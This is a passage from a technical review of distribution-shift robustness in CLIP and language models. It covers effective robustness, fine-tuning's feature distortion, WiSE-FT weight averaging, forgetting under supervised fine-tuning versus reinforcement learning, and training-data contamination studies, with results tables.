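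Among models trained on only a few SQuAD examples, those with a new output layer that marks the answer in the passage were about as robust as the fully fine-tuned models. Those that wrote the answer as text, as they had learned to do in pretraining, were more robust. For the GPT models in this second group, effective robustness fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, much as it did for CLIP's probes. Training on these examples changed the models' weights, so the experiment does not show what happens when a user adds demonstrations to a prompt.

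Effective robustness did not depend much on model size within the BERT and GPT-2 families. Two training methods designed for robustness brought no noticeable gain, and neither did methods that update only a small share of the weights. The last result is a little surprising, since one might expect updating fewer weights to preserve more of the model's original behaviour.

The pattern also varied between datasets. On SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with text from Google searches, GPT-J and the largest OPT model were the only zero-shot or in-context models that were more robust than supervised ones. On a new set of questions about Wikipedia, every model scored nearly as well as on SQuAD, so prompting could do little to improve robustness. Awadalla and colleagues used only one reference dataset and caution that models adapted to another domain might behave differently.

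*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for newer language models in a much more artificial setting. It tests them on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. Fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning on new strings from the language in the examples, but the two methods did almost equally well on increasingly different languages. As in the SQuAD experiments, the extra accuracy from fine-tuning did not carry over to the shifted data. However, in-context results varied a lot between models, while fine-tuned models reached similar levels, so the comparison depends on which model is used.

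### When consistency is not enough

A classifier that guesses at random is consistent because it is equally bad on every dataset. CLIP comes close to random guessing on some specialised tasks. Singh and colleagues tested it on iWildCam, which has wildlife-camera pictures of 182 animal species and where the shift is to new cameras. They also tested it on Camelyon, which has microscope images of tissue that may contain a tumour and where the shift is to new hospitals.

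They compared zero-shot CLIP with classifiers trained on the fixed outputs of CLIP and of DINO, a model trained on ImageNet images without labels. The classifiers' training sets contained between about 1,400 and 30,000 labelled images from the task, and the table gives the classifiers' accuracy averaged over three training-set sizes.

| Model | iWildCam, reference (%) | iWildCam, new cameras (%) | Camelyon, reference (%) | Camelyon, new hospital (%) |
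|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 9.67 | 16.82 | 50.48 | 51.55 |
| Classifier on CLIP | 23.75 | 19.10 | 84.90 | 77.30 |
| Classifier on DINO | 27.40 | 19.82 | 86.93 | 84.33 |

On iWildCam, zero-shot CLIP was more accurate on the new cameras than on the reference pictures, and its effective robustness was 8.46 points, but it was the least accurate of the three models on both. Its relative robustness was −23.17 points compared with an ImageNet-pretrained model trained on the full iWildCam training set, which implies that the ImageNet-pretrained model reached about 40% accuracy on the new cameras.

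On Camelyon, zero-shot CLIP was barely more accurate than chance. Effective robustness is misleading here for a different reason. Singh and colleagues report −14.63 points, which implies that the line predicts about 66% accuracy at the new hospital for a model that was only guessing on the reference images, an implausible improvement. The line fits this dataset badly (R² = 0.50), and in such cases Singh and colleagues recommend looking at relative robustness, which was −28.54 for CLIP.

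These tests do not contradict the results on ImageNet's variants. Zero-shot CLIP was far ahead of classifiers trained on a few ImageNet pictures per class, both on ImageNet and on its variants. Web captions name everyday objects much more often than they describe tissue under a microscope, so a large input or mapping gap may explain why the results differ. Whatever the cause, a user can't assume that a model with high effective robustness on ImageNet's variants will be usable on medical images, let alone robust.

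### The choice of reference distribution

The calculations for CLIP all use ImageNet as the reference distribution, and Shi and colleagues show that this choice can reverse the result. They compared standard ImageNet models with CLIP models they had trained on YFCC, a dataset of about 15 million captioned images. All the models classified the images in ImageNetV2.

The YFCC models appeared more robust than the ImageNet models when ImageNet was the reference, but less robust when the reference was test images from YFCC. The models and their accuracies on ImageNetV2 were the same in both cases. A model tends to score lower on a reference set that does not match its training data, so the line predicts a low accuracy under shift, which the model easily exceeds.

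Shi and colleagues therefore use two reference sets, one for each kind of training data. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two sets, a plane takes the place of the line:

logit(β(x, y)) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b

The plane predicts accuracy under shift much better than the line. The line explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, and the plane explained 98%, across models trained on ImageNet, on images and captions from LAION (another web collection), or on a mixture of both. With the plane, the average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 5.96 points to zero, and that of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77.

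The advantage also shrank for existing CLIP-style models that Shi and colleagues had not used to fit the plane. Those trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 22.59 points with one reference set and 1.30 with two. On ImageNet-R, 7.49 points remained, but Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models generally have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers.

This objection concerns the explanation for CLIP's accuracy and doesn't change the accuracy itself. A zero-shot CLIP model still recognises many sketches that an ImageNet classifier gets wrong, which is what matters to someone who has to sort sketches. But the two-reference calculation suggests that CLIP's accuracy on sketches is about what one would expect from its accuracy on data like its training data. The calculation gives no evidence that zero-shot use makes a model generalise unusually far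 beyond what it learned from.

Some of the earlier findings hold either way. For example, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 77.60% to 65.60% after fine-tuning, and comparing these two measurements requires no fitted line or reference distribution.

Outsiders cannot apply the method to models with private training data, including OpenAI's original CLIP, because it requires a test set that represents each model's training data. The YFCC and LAION test sets were labeled automatically from captions, so some labels are probably wrong. Shi and colleagues propose extending the method to language data. Their objection may well apply to Awadalla and colleagues' results too, because SQuAD matches the training data of the fine-tuned models better than that of the zero-shot ones.

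### Newer vision models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover more models but use different measures of robustness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 image classifiers and found that vision-language models, which include CLIP, were strongly robust to changes of domain such as sketches and silhouettes. They measured this robustness by dividing accuracy under shift by accuracy on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues' model A would score 0.94 and model B 0.84, so this ratio is also higher for more consistent models, but it doesn't adjust for the drop that is normal at a given accuracy. Linear probes on models pretrained without labels showed a similar trade-off, since they were more robust to new domains than supervised models but did worse on most of the study's measures.

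Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that older corruption tests are too easy for models trained on web-scale data, which already contains blurred and noisy pictures. They designed six distortions that should be rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. The scores of nine models pretrained on the same LAION data had a standard deviation of about 27 points on these images, compared with about 10 on older benchmarks. The images were also very hard for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general models from 2024 that accept images and text. Even so, the best models in the study matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. Many of the models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so these results show progress in robustness but not that zero-shot use caused it.

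*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports large drops in accuracy for zero-shot CLIP on natural images that are hard to classify, to 38.25% on one set. A version of CLIP designed for robustness scored even lower on ImageNet-A, at 34.17%. When models had to mark the pixels that belong to an object, the newer SigLIP2 kept more of its accuracy than the other models compared, although difficult images and misleading text reduced the quality of the results overall.

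## Why does fine-tuning lose part of that robustness?

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on data for one task, which brings back the gap between training and test data found in supervised learning. That gap alone does not explain why CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by 12 points in the example above. CLIP classified paintings and sculptures well before fine-tuning, so training on photographs must have damaged something it relied on to do so.

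### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proposed an explanation and proved it for a simple model with two linear layers:

prediction = vᵀBx

The matrix B turns an input x into a shorter list of k features, and the output layer v combines these into a prediction. Pretraining supplies B. It supplies no v for the new task, so developers usually start v at zero or at random values. A linear probe trains only v, while fine-tuning changes both layers. For one training example (x, y) and a step size η, fine-tuning changes the features by

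change in B = η · (y − vᵀBx) · v xᵀ

The bracket is the current error. It is large while the output layer is still wrong, so the features can change a lot early in training, but only along directions that occur in the training inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and the features along u do not change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

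For example, suppose x consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂, so the correct value of v is 2. In all the training examples, x₂ is 0.

- A linear probe leaves the feature alone and raises v from 0 to 2. Its predictions are correct for every input.
- Fine-tuning in very small steps raises v and the feature's weight on x₁ together, until their product is 2. This happens at v ≈ 1.25, when the feature is about 1.6x₁ + x₂. The prediction is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct on the training data and wrong whenever x₂ is not 0.

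For the general model, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower limit on the average squared error under shift, L_ood:

√L_ood ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ² / ‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

- σ measures how far the shifted inputs extend in the direction where they vary least.
- cos θ is above zero if the pretrained features depend on directions missing from the training data.
- φ measures how far the output layer is from the correct one at the start of training.
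- ‖w‖ is the size of the correct rule's weights.
- ε is the error in the pretrained features.

In the proof, the features in the missing directions never change, so predictions there can become accurate only if v gets close to its correct value. If v starts far away, it has to change a lot, and the features along the training directions change with it, which causes errors along those directions. The limit holds at every moment of training, so stopping early does not avoid it. A linear probe has no error under shift if the pretrained features are perfect. When they are imperfect, a probe cannot fit the training data exactly, but fine-tuning can correct the features, which is why fine-tuning tends to be more accurate on the reference distribution.

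### Training the output layer first

The limit shrinks to zero as φ approaches zero, which suggests training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model, starting from the probe's output layer. In the small example, fine-tuning would start with v = 2 and no error, so nothing would change. Kumar and colleagues' proof that this method works covers only perfect features, where the probe alone would be enough, so the evidence for using it in other cases comes from experiments.

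They tested ten shifts. One classifier learned to recognise "bear" from black bears and sloth bears, for example, and then received pictures of brown bears and polar bears. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Reference distribution (%) | Under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, but three of those shifts account for most of the average gap. The probe led by 24 points when classifiers were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, and by 18 points each on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Fine-tuning did better on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, two test sets that closely replicate the reference data. It also did better on the animal pictures under shift (71% against 66%) when Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained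 model, as the theory predicts for poor features.

Measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. On the animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the feature vectors of reference images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The reference images' features moved more, as predicted, but in the linear model the features in unseen directions do not move at all. Starting fine-tuning from a trained probe reduced both distances to about 0.001, which fits the claim that a bad output layer causes most of the movement.

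However, a random output layer cannot be the whole cause. CLIP's text encoder can supply an initial output layer that already classifies well. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned a large CLIP model from this starting point, and its average accuracy on five shifts still fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

How much robustness is lost also depends on training settings that barely affect accuracy on the reference data. In one of their comparisons, two learning rates (which set the size of each weight update) gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who chooses settings by ImageNet accuracy alone would not notice this difference in robustness.

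### Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues' remedy, WiSE-FT, leaves fine-tuning as it is and then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

θ_α = (1 − α) · θ_zero-shot + α · θ_fine-tuned

At α = 0 this is the zero-shot model, and at α = 1 the fine-tuned one. If accuracy simply moved in a straight line between the two, the halfway model would reach 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% under shift. It actually reached 86.8% and 76.9%, which is better than either model on both measures:

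| Test set | Zero-shot, α = 0 (%) | Halfway, α = 0.5 (%) | Fine-tuned, α = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

As α rises from 0, accuracy on all these test sets stays on or above the straight line, and on each set some value of α makes the averaged model more accurate than either endpoint. The best value differs between test sets, but choosing it with hindsight raised average accuracy under shift only to 77.4%. Wortsman and colleagues therefore recommend 0.5 when a developer knows nothing about the shift.

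The reason is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the output layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two classifiers' scores. Suppose the zero-shot classifier gives a sketch a score of 6 for "lemon" and 2 for "orange", while the fine-tuned one gives 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so the combined classifier predicts "lemon", matching the zero-shot classifier, whose scores are further apart. The zero-shot classifier had the larger margin between its two highest scores on most of the shifted datasets, and the fine-tuned one did on ImageNet. The combined prediction therefore tended to match that of whichever classifier was more accurate on the dataset.

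This argument does not cover a whole network, whose outputs are not linear in its weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights typically gives a network no better than an untrained one. WiSE-FT avoids this because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot model it is averaged with. Earlier studies had found that error often stays low along the straight line between the weights of two networks with a shared starting point. Wortsman and colleagues observed the same for CLIP but do not explain why accuracy under shift peaks along that line.

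The method needs a pretrained model that can already attempt the task, even if it does so poorly. Zero-shot accuracy was below 30% on wildlife-camera and satellite images, but averaging still raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy under distribution shift by 6.2 and 3.5 percentage points, respectively.

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, looked for an internal sign of the lost robustness in CLIP-style models from six pretraining datasets. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered effective robustness, but for almost all the datasets a significant part remained, whereas models trained only on ImageNet had none. In many of the zero-shot models, a few components of the image vector were far larger than the rest. They measured this by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the components after rescaling them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is 3 for a bell curve and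 much higher with extreme values. Kurtosis dropped after fine-tuning, and it closely followed effective robustness along the path between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. This correlation doesn't show that losing the large components causes the loss of robustness.

### Lost abilities or a different task?

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on worked answers, lowered language models' scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. Such losses can hurt performance even on the new task when a request needs both old and new abilities. For example, a model fine-tuned on mathematics may solve a problem correctly but still fail the request because it has forgotten how to follow an instruction to use only lowercase letters.

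A low score does not prove that the ability has gone. If z is the prompt, y an answer and h a possible task, one can describe a language model as a mixture:

p(y | z) = Σ_h p(h | z) · p(y | z, h)

Fine-tuning could reduce how well the model does each task, or it could change which task the model infers from the prompt. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the sentiment of reviews, and a user then asks for a review's topic. If the model originally gave the topic task a probability of 90% and the sentiment task 10%, and fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the sentiment task by 20, the probability of the topic task falls to 31%. The model will then often answer "positive" when the right answer is "film", even though it may still be able to identify topics as well as before.

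Kotha and colleagues proposed this account of forgetting in 2024 and, according to *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), also hold that a carefully selected prompt can recover what a model seems to have forgotten. When prompting succeeds, it is strong evidence for the account, because a prompt changes no weights. *Retaining by Doing* also cites work in which a little retraining revived lost abilities, but this is weaker evidence, since the model may have relearned them quickly. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) cites further studies suggesting that fine-tuning often modifies a network's existing mechanisms without replacing them entirely.

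### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers also adapt language models with reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes its own answers, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. Several studies since 2025 have compared what a model retains after each method.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Because training settings affect the result, they trained dozens of models with each method, reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and compared the best combinations of old and new accuracy. As accuracy on the new task rose, the old scores hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. A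 robot-control model showed the same pattern when it learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

Shenfeld and colleagues relate forgetting to how far training changes the model's answers on the new task. They measure this with the KL divergence, averaged over the task's questions x:

KL = Σ_y p_before(y | x) · ln( p_before(y | x) / p_after(y | x) )

They tested the idea on a small network that had learned to label both clothing and handwritten digits. The new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Suppose the network initially spreads its probability evenly over 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 when it sees a 4. RL can leave this distribution unchanged, for a KL of 0. SFT that labels every even digit 0 might move 96% of the probability to 0 and leave 1% on each of the others, which gets the parity right too but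 has a KL of about 2.1.

Across training methods and settings, KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. This counts against *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), which attributes forgetting to SFT's larger weight changes. Shenfeld and colleagues then computed the correct labels that would change the network's outputs least. The network forgot even less after SFT on those labels than after RL, so the choice of labels mattered more than the algorithm. For the language models, KL explained only 71% of the variation in forgetting.

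RL keeps the KL small because it trains on-policy, on answers the model currently produces. In the chemistry task, a version of RL that used only the model's correct answers retained old abilities about as well as full RL, while a method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. For SFT, they trained on correct answers from a larger model. For RL, they used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average drop on the other tasks in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

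| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
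| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT on answers from the original model also caused severe forgetting. When the researchers collected new answers from the model being trained at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. But Chen and colleagues did not always find the link between forgetting and KL that Shenfeld and colleagues report, so the evidence is stronger for the role of on-policy data than for the KL explanation.

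Even that role is now in dispute. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the general-knowledge experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the model SFT had damaged most. With a lower learning rate and fewer examples per update, SFT matched RL on the new task, and the model kept essentially all of its old abilities. In a tool-use task, a gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, a difference of one question out of 97, but 9.27 points higher on old ones.

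Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when training on answers from the original model. The lower rate reduced forgetting but never reached the same accuracy on the new task. Joshi and colleagues also changed the number of examples per update, which may explain part of the disagreement. They mostly compare SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model sees the worked answer in its prompt and guides the model's own attempts. Self-distillation worked across a wider range of settings than SFT, but it could also cause a lot of forgetting when tuned only for the new task. RL may have the same advantage, but Joshi and colleagues tested it less thoroughly.

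Researchers also disagree about whether RL generalises better than SFT to shifted versions of the new task. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reproduced an influential result that models trained with SFT and then RL did better under shift than models at the end of SFT. But tests throughout SFT always found an earlier point at which the model beat the RL model. The later SFT had destroyed some of this ability, and RL mostly restored it. RL alone could reduce accuracy under shift if the model was not yet competent at the task. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) goes further and reports that SFT generalises as well as RL, or better, when the training data are suitable.

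These experiments used models that are small by current standards. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off for SFT at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, but they caution that nobody knows how the link with KL behaves in the largest models.

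## Is the robustness generalisation, or wider coverage of the data?

Wider coverage of the data explains most of CLIP's advantage on drawings and paintings, but generalisation explains some of it. CLIP may have learned what a lemon looks like from photographs well enough to recognise a sketch of one. Or its 400 million web images may have included so many sketches that a test on sketches contained little that was new. Either would produce a high score on ImageNet Sketch. To tell them apart, researchers have removed increasing numbers of images that resemble the test from the training data, then trained new models on the rest.

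### Captions, training objective or data

CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet classifiers in its captions, training objective and images. Fang and colleagues studied these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022) and found that the data mattered most for effective robustness. As Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues describe that study in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), models trained on the same data had similar effective robustness, whether they learned from captions, from class labels, or from images alone followed by fine-tuning. Network design and dataset size also made little difference.

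Captions themselves don't seem to make models robust, because the models with captions did no better on the same images. They may still help a little, since Xue and colleagues reported in 2024 that rich captions contribute to robustness. Captions also matter indirectly, because they let developers train on web images that nobody has labelled.

Nguyen and colleagues tested in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) whether combining several sources of captioned images improves robustness. A model trained on a mixture had an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone. For example, if one source gives 10 points on some shift and another gives 2, a mixture might give 6. Adding the weaker source to the stronger one would then enlarge the dataset but make the model less robust on that shift. This counts against the idea that robustness comes from having more images alone, but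 it does not show why one source is better than another. Each source contained photographs, drawings and other kinds of picture, so a better source's advantage could come from varied photographs or from pictures like those in the test.

### Removing the closest matches

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that researchers use to reproduce CLIP. They turned every image into a vector with a CLIP image encoder. For each test image t, they then found the most similar image x in a training set D:

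s(t, D) = max over x in D of cos(t, x)

LAION-400M contained near duplicates (copies with at most small shifts or crops) of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. Among ImageNet's own validation photographs, 0.14% had near duplicates in LAION-400M and 2.67% had them in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy follows the same pattern, since CLIP models do better than ImageNet models on sketches and worse on ImageNet's photographs.

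Accuracy also rose with similarity. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. Similarity may not be the only cause, because common objects probably have more close matches and may also be easier to recognise. The duplicates are also too few to raise overall accuracy much. If accuracy on 3.1% of the sketches is 20 points above the average, those sketches add only about 0.6 points.

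A stronger test is to remove the similar images and train again. The researchers used ImageNet to decide how similar was too similar:

remove x from LAION if cos(t, x) > s(t, ImageNet) for any test image t

Suppose the ImageNet image closest to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.55. The rule removes every LAION image with a higher similarity to that sketch, and repeats this for every test image. No remaining LAION image is then closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet image is. The researchers also added ImageNet's training images to the data, with captions such as "a photo of a dog", so that the nearest similarities matched exactly. This gives the models some training on ImageNet's classes, but leaving these images out produced similar trends.

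They started from a version of LAION with about 200 million images, from which they had removed duplicates and very similar pictures. Applying the rule to six test sets together removed 12.4 million images, about 6% of the data. They trained a new CLIP model on the rest:

| Test set | Before pruning (%) | After pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.66 | 68.05 |
| ImageNetV2 | 59.70 | 58.61 |
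| ImageNet Sketch | 50.21 | 44.12 |
| ImageNet-R | 72.90 | 67.88 |
| ImageNet-A | 23.33 | 22.15 |
| ObjectNet | 43.99 | 44.39 |

Accuracy fell by 5 or 6 points on the two test sets of sketches and other renditions and hardly changed elsewhere. Another model, trained on data pruned only of images similar to ImageNet Sketch, scored 68.34% on ImageNet and 44.78% on the sketches. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. The training images most similar to the test images therefore explain only a small part of the gap of more than 30 points, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the scale and diversity of CLIP's training data lead it to learn features that generalise better.

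But the rule left many drawings in the data. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed close matches such as similar sketches of dogs, but a sketch of a cat could stay if it was different enough. The model could then combine what it had learned about dogs from photographs with what it had learned about drawing style from sketches of cats. The researchers recognised this possibility, but they did not try to remove all sketches because it was unclear whether, for example, a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph should count as one.

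### Removing the whole domain

In 2024 the same group took up this harder task of studying domain contamination, which occurs when the training data includes the style or domain that a test was meant to hold out, even without copies of the test items. One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images with fine texture, such as photographs, counted as natural, and images with flat or simplified texture, such as most drawings and paintings, counted as renditions. An image of a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, for example, counted as ambiguous.

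The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to the deduplicated LAION images. They kept an image only if the classifier's confidence passed a threshold at which it was right 98% of the time on validation data. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and left 64% of the collection in the ambiguous class. At least 7.9% of the images were therefore renditions, and the estimate rose to 13.9% with the classifiers' ordinary thresholds. The corresponding figures for ImageNet's training set were 0.4% and 1.2%.

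The test sets were not pure either. Among 1,000 hand-labelled images from ImageNet-R, which is supposed to contain only renditions, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous. The researchers therefore made cleaned versions of the test sets as well. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different collections of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five with natural images and seven with renditions:

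| Training images | Natural images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| 57 million chosen at random from LAION | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Neither dataset size nor the exclusion of ambiguous images can explain this, because the size stayed the same and the mixed collections contained no ambiguous images. On the original test sets, the model trained on natural images scored somewhat higher on renditions (21.98%), as expected if some of the supposed renditions were photographs.

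The model trained on natural images alone lost effective robustness only on renditions. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist mostly of photographs, it had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all kinds of LAION image. On the rendition datasets, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, its effective robustness was much closer to that of ordinary ImageNet models. Removing the few renditions from ImageNet's training set did not significantly change the accuracy of classifiers trained on it, so they probably do not affect the baseline.

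These results are compatible with the 2023 experiment because the two removed different images. The 2023 pruning removed the images closest to the test, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than 11 million, were still renditions. CLIP can do well on a test sketch without having seen a near copy if it has seen millions of other sketches. Removing the sketches and other renditions eliminates most of its advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore reject the earlier interpretation, though the earlier measurements still stand. The finding also agrees with Shi and colleagues' calculation, in which CLIP's accuracy under shift was about what would be predicted from its accuracy on data like its own training data.

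Some generalisation from photographs to drawings remains. Each rendition test has at least 200 classes, so guessing would give at most 0.5% accuracy, far below 17.81%. A model trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests.

The researchers did not balance the objects in the two collections, so removing the renditions may have taken more training examples from some classes than from others. The largest collection also had only 57 million images, while the original CLIP was trained on 400 million. However, on most rendition tests, models trained only on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random LAION images, and this ratio was stable between 4 million and 57 million images, so the result may well hold at larger scales.

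### Distortions that the web should not contain

Removing a domain requires access to the training data and the money to train a new model. A cheaper way to avoid contamination is to create test images that no web collection is likely to contain, as Li and colleagues did with the six distortions of LAION-C. Besides the mosaic described above, they shifted parts of each picture sideways, redrew it in bent vertical lines, changed its brightness in a checkerboard pattern, and covered it with geometric shapes or with small patches of other pictures ("stickers"). Each distortion has five strengths. The model chooses among 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy.

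The researchers checked whether the images were unusual by computing the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of image features in two collections. The distance from LAION was about 70 for the new images and about 40 for ImageNet-C, an older test with blur, noise and similar damage. The researchers also cite the models' lower accuracy as evidence of novelty, but this is less convincing because they chose and adjusted the distortions partly to be difficult.

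They tested 58 image classifiers as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a laboratory, 19 people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class, for a total of 11,400 trials. The table compares EVA-G, the most accurate classifier overall, with GPT-4o and the human participants:

| Distortion | EVA-G (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Best human (%) | Average human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
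| Mosaic | 48.8 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 45.4 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Shifted segments | 70.8 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Brightness checkerboard | 97.2 | 80.1 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2% overall, so both prompted models did better than the average person. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached 19.9%. If the distortions are as rare on the web as Li and colleagues intended, coverage of the test style cannot explain the high scores, so the better models must generalise to some unfamiliar images.

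It is less clear what the models generalise from. The researchers made these pictures from ImageNet's validation photographs, so the objects and backgrounds are ordinary. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object on average, yet some models still choose the right class. Li and colleagues suspect that these models use the visible background, which would help only while objects appear in their usual surroundings. The models and the participants also tended to make mistakes on different images. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images, their agreement ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45.

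The test may also underestimate what the models could do with a little extra training. After fine-tuning on distorted training pictures, one large CLIP-based classifier improved from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the images contained more usable information than the model had been extracting. Training on the test style also brought a large gain in the experiment with renditions.

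### How many examples does a concept need?

Coverage can also mean coverage of concepts. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept occurs in its pretraining data. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, including kinds of aircraft, foods and bird species. They searched the captions for each concept's name and used an image-tagging model to search the images. They counted an image-caption pair only if the concept appeared in both. This matters because many captions do not describe their images. In 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC, the image and the caption shared none of the concepts found.

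For ten CLIP models trained on four datasets, zero-shot accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count n:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

The table shows this for one network design, ViT-B/16, trained on three datasets. CC-3M and CC-12M contain roughly 3 million and 12 million captioned images.

| Pairs with the concept | CC-3M (%) | CC-12M (%) | LAION-400M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
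| 0 found | 4.27 | 16.48 | 51.77 |
| 1–10 | 11.98 | 25.59 | 52.09 |
| 10–100 | 17.21 | 32.07 | 57.12 |
| 100–1,000 | 27.48 | 45.65 | 61.32 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39.24 | 57.06 | 70.73 |

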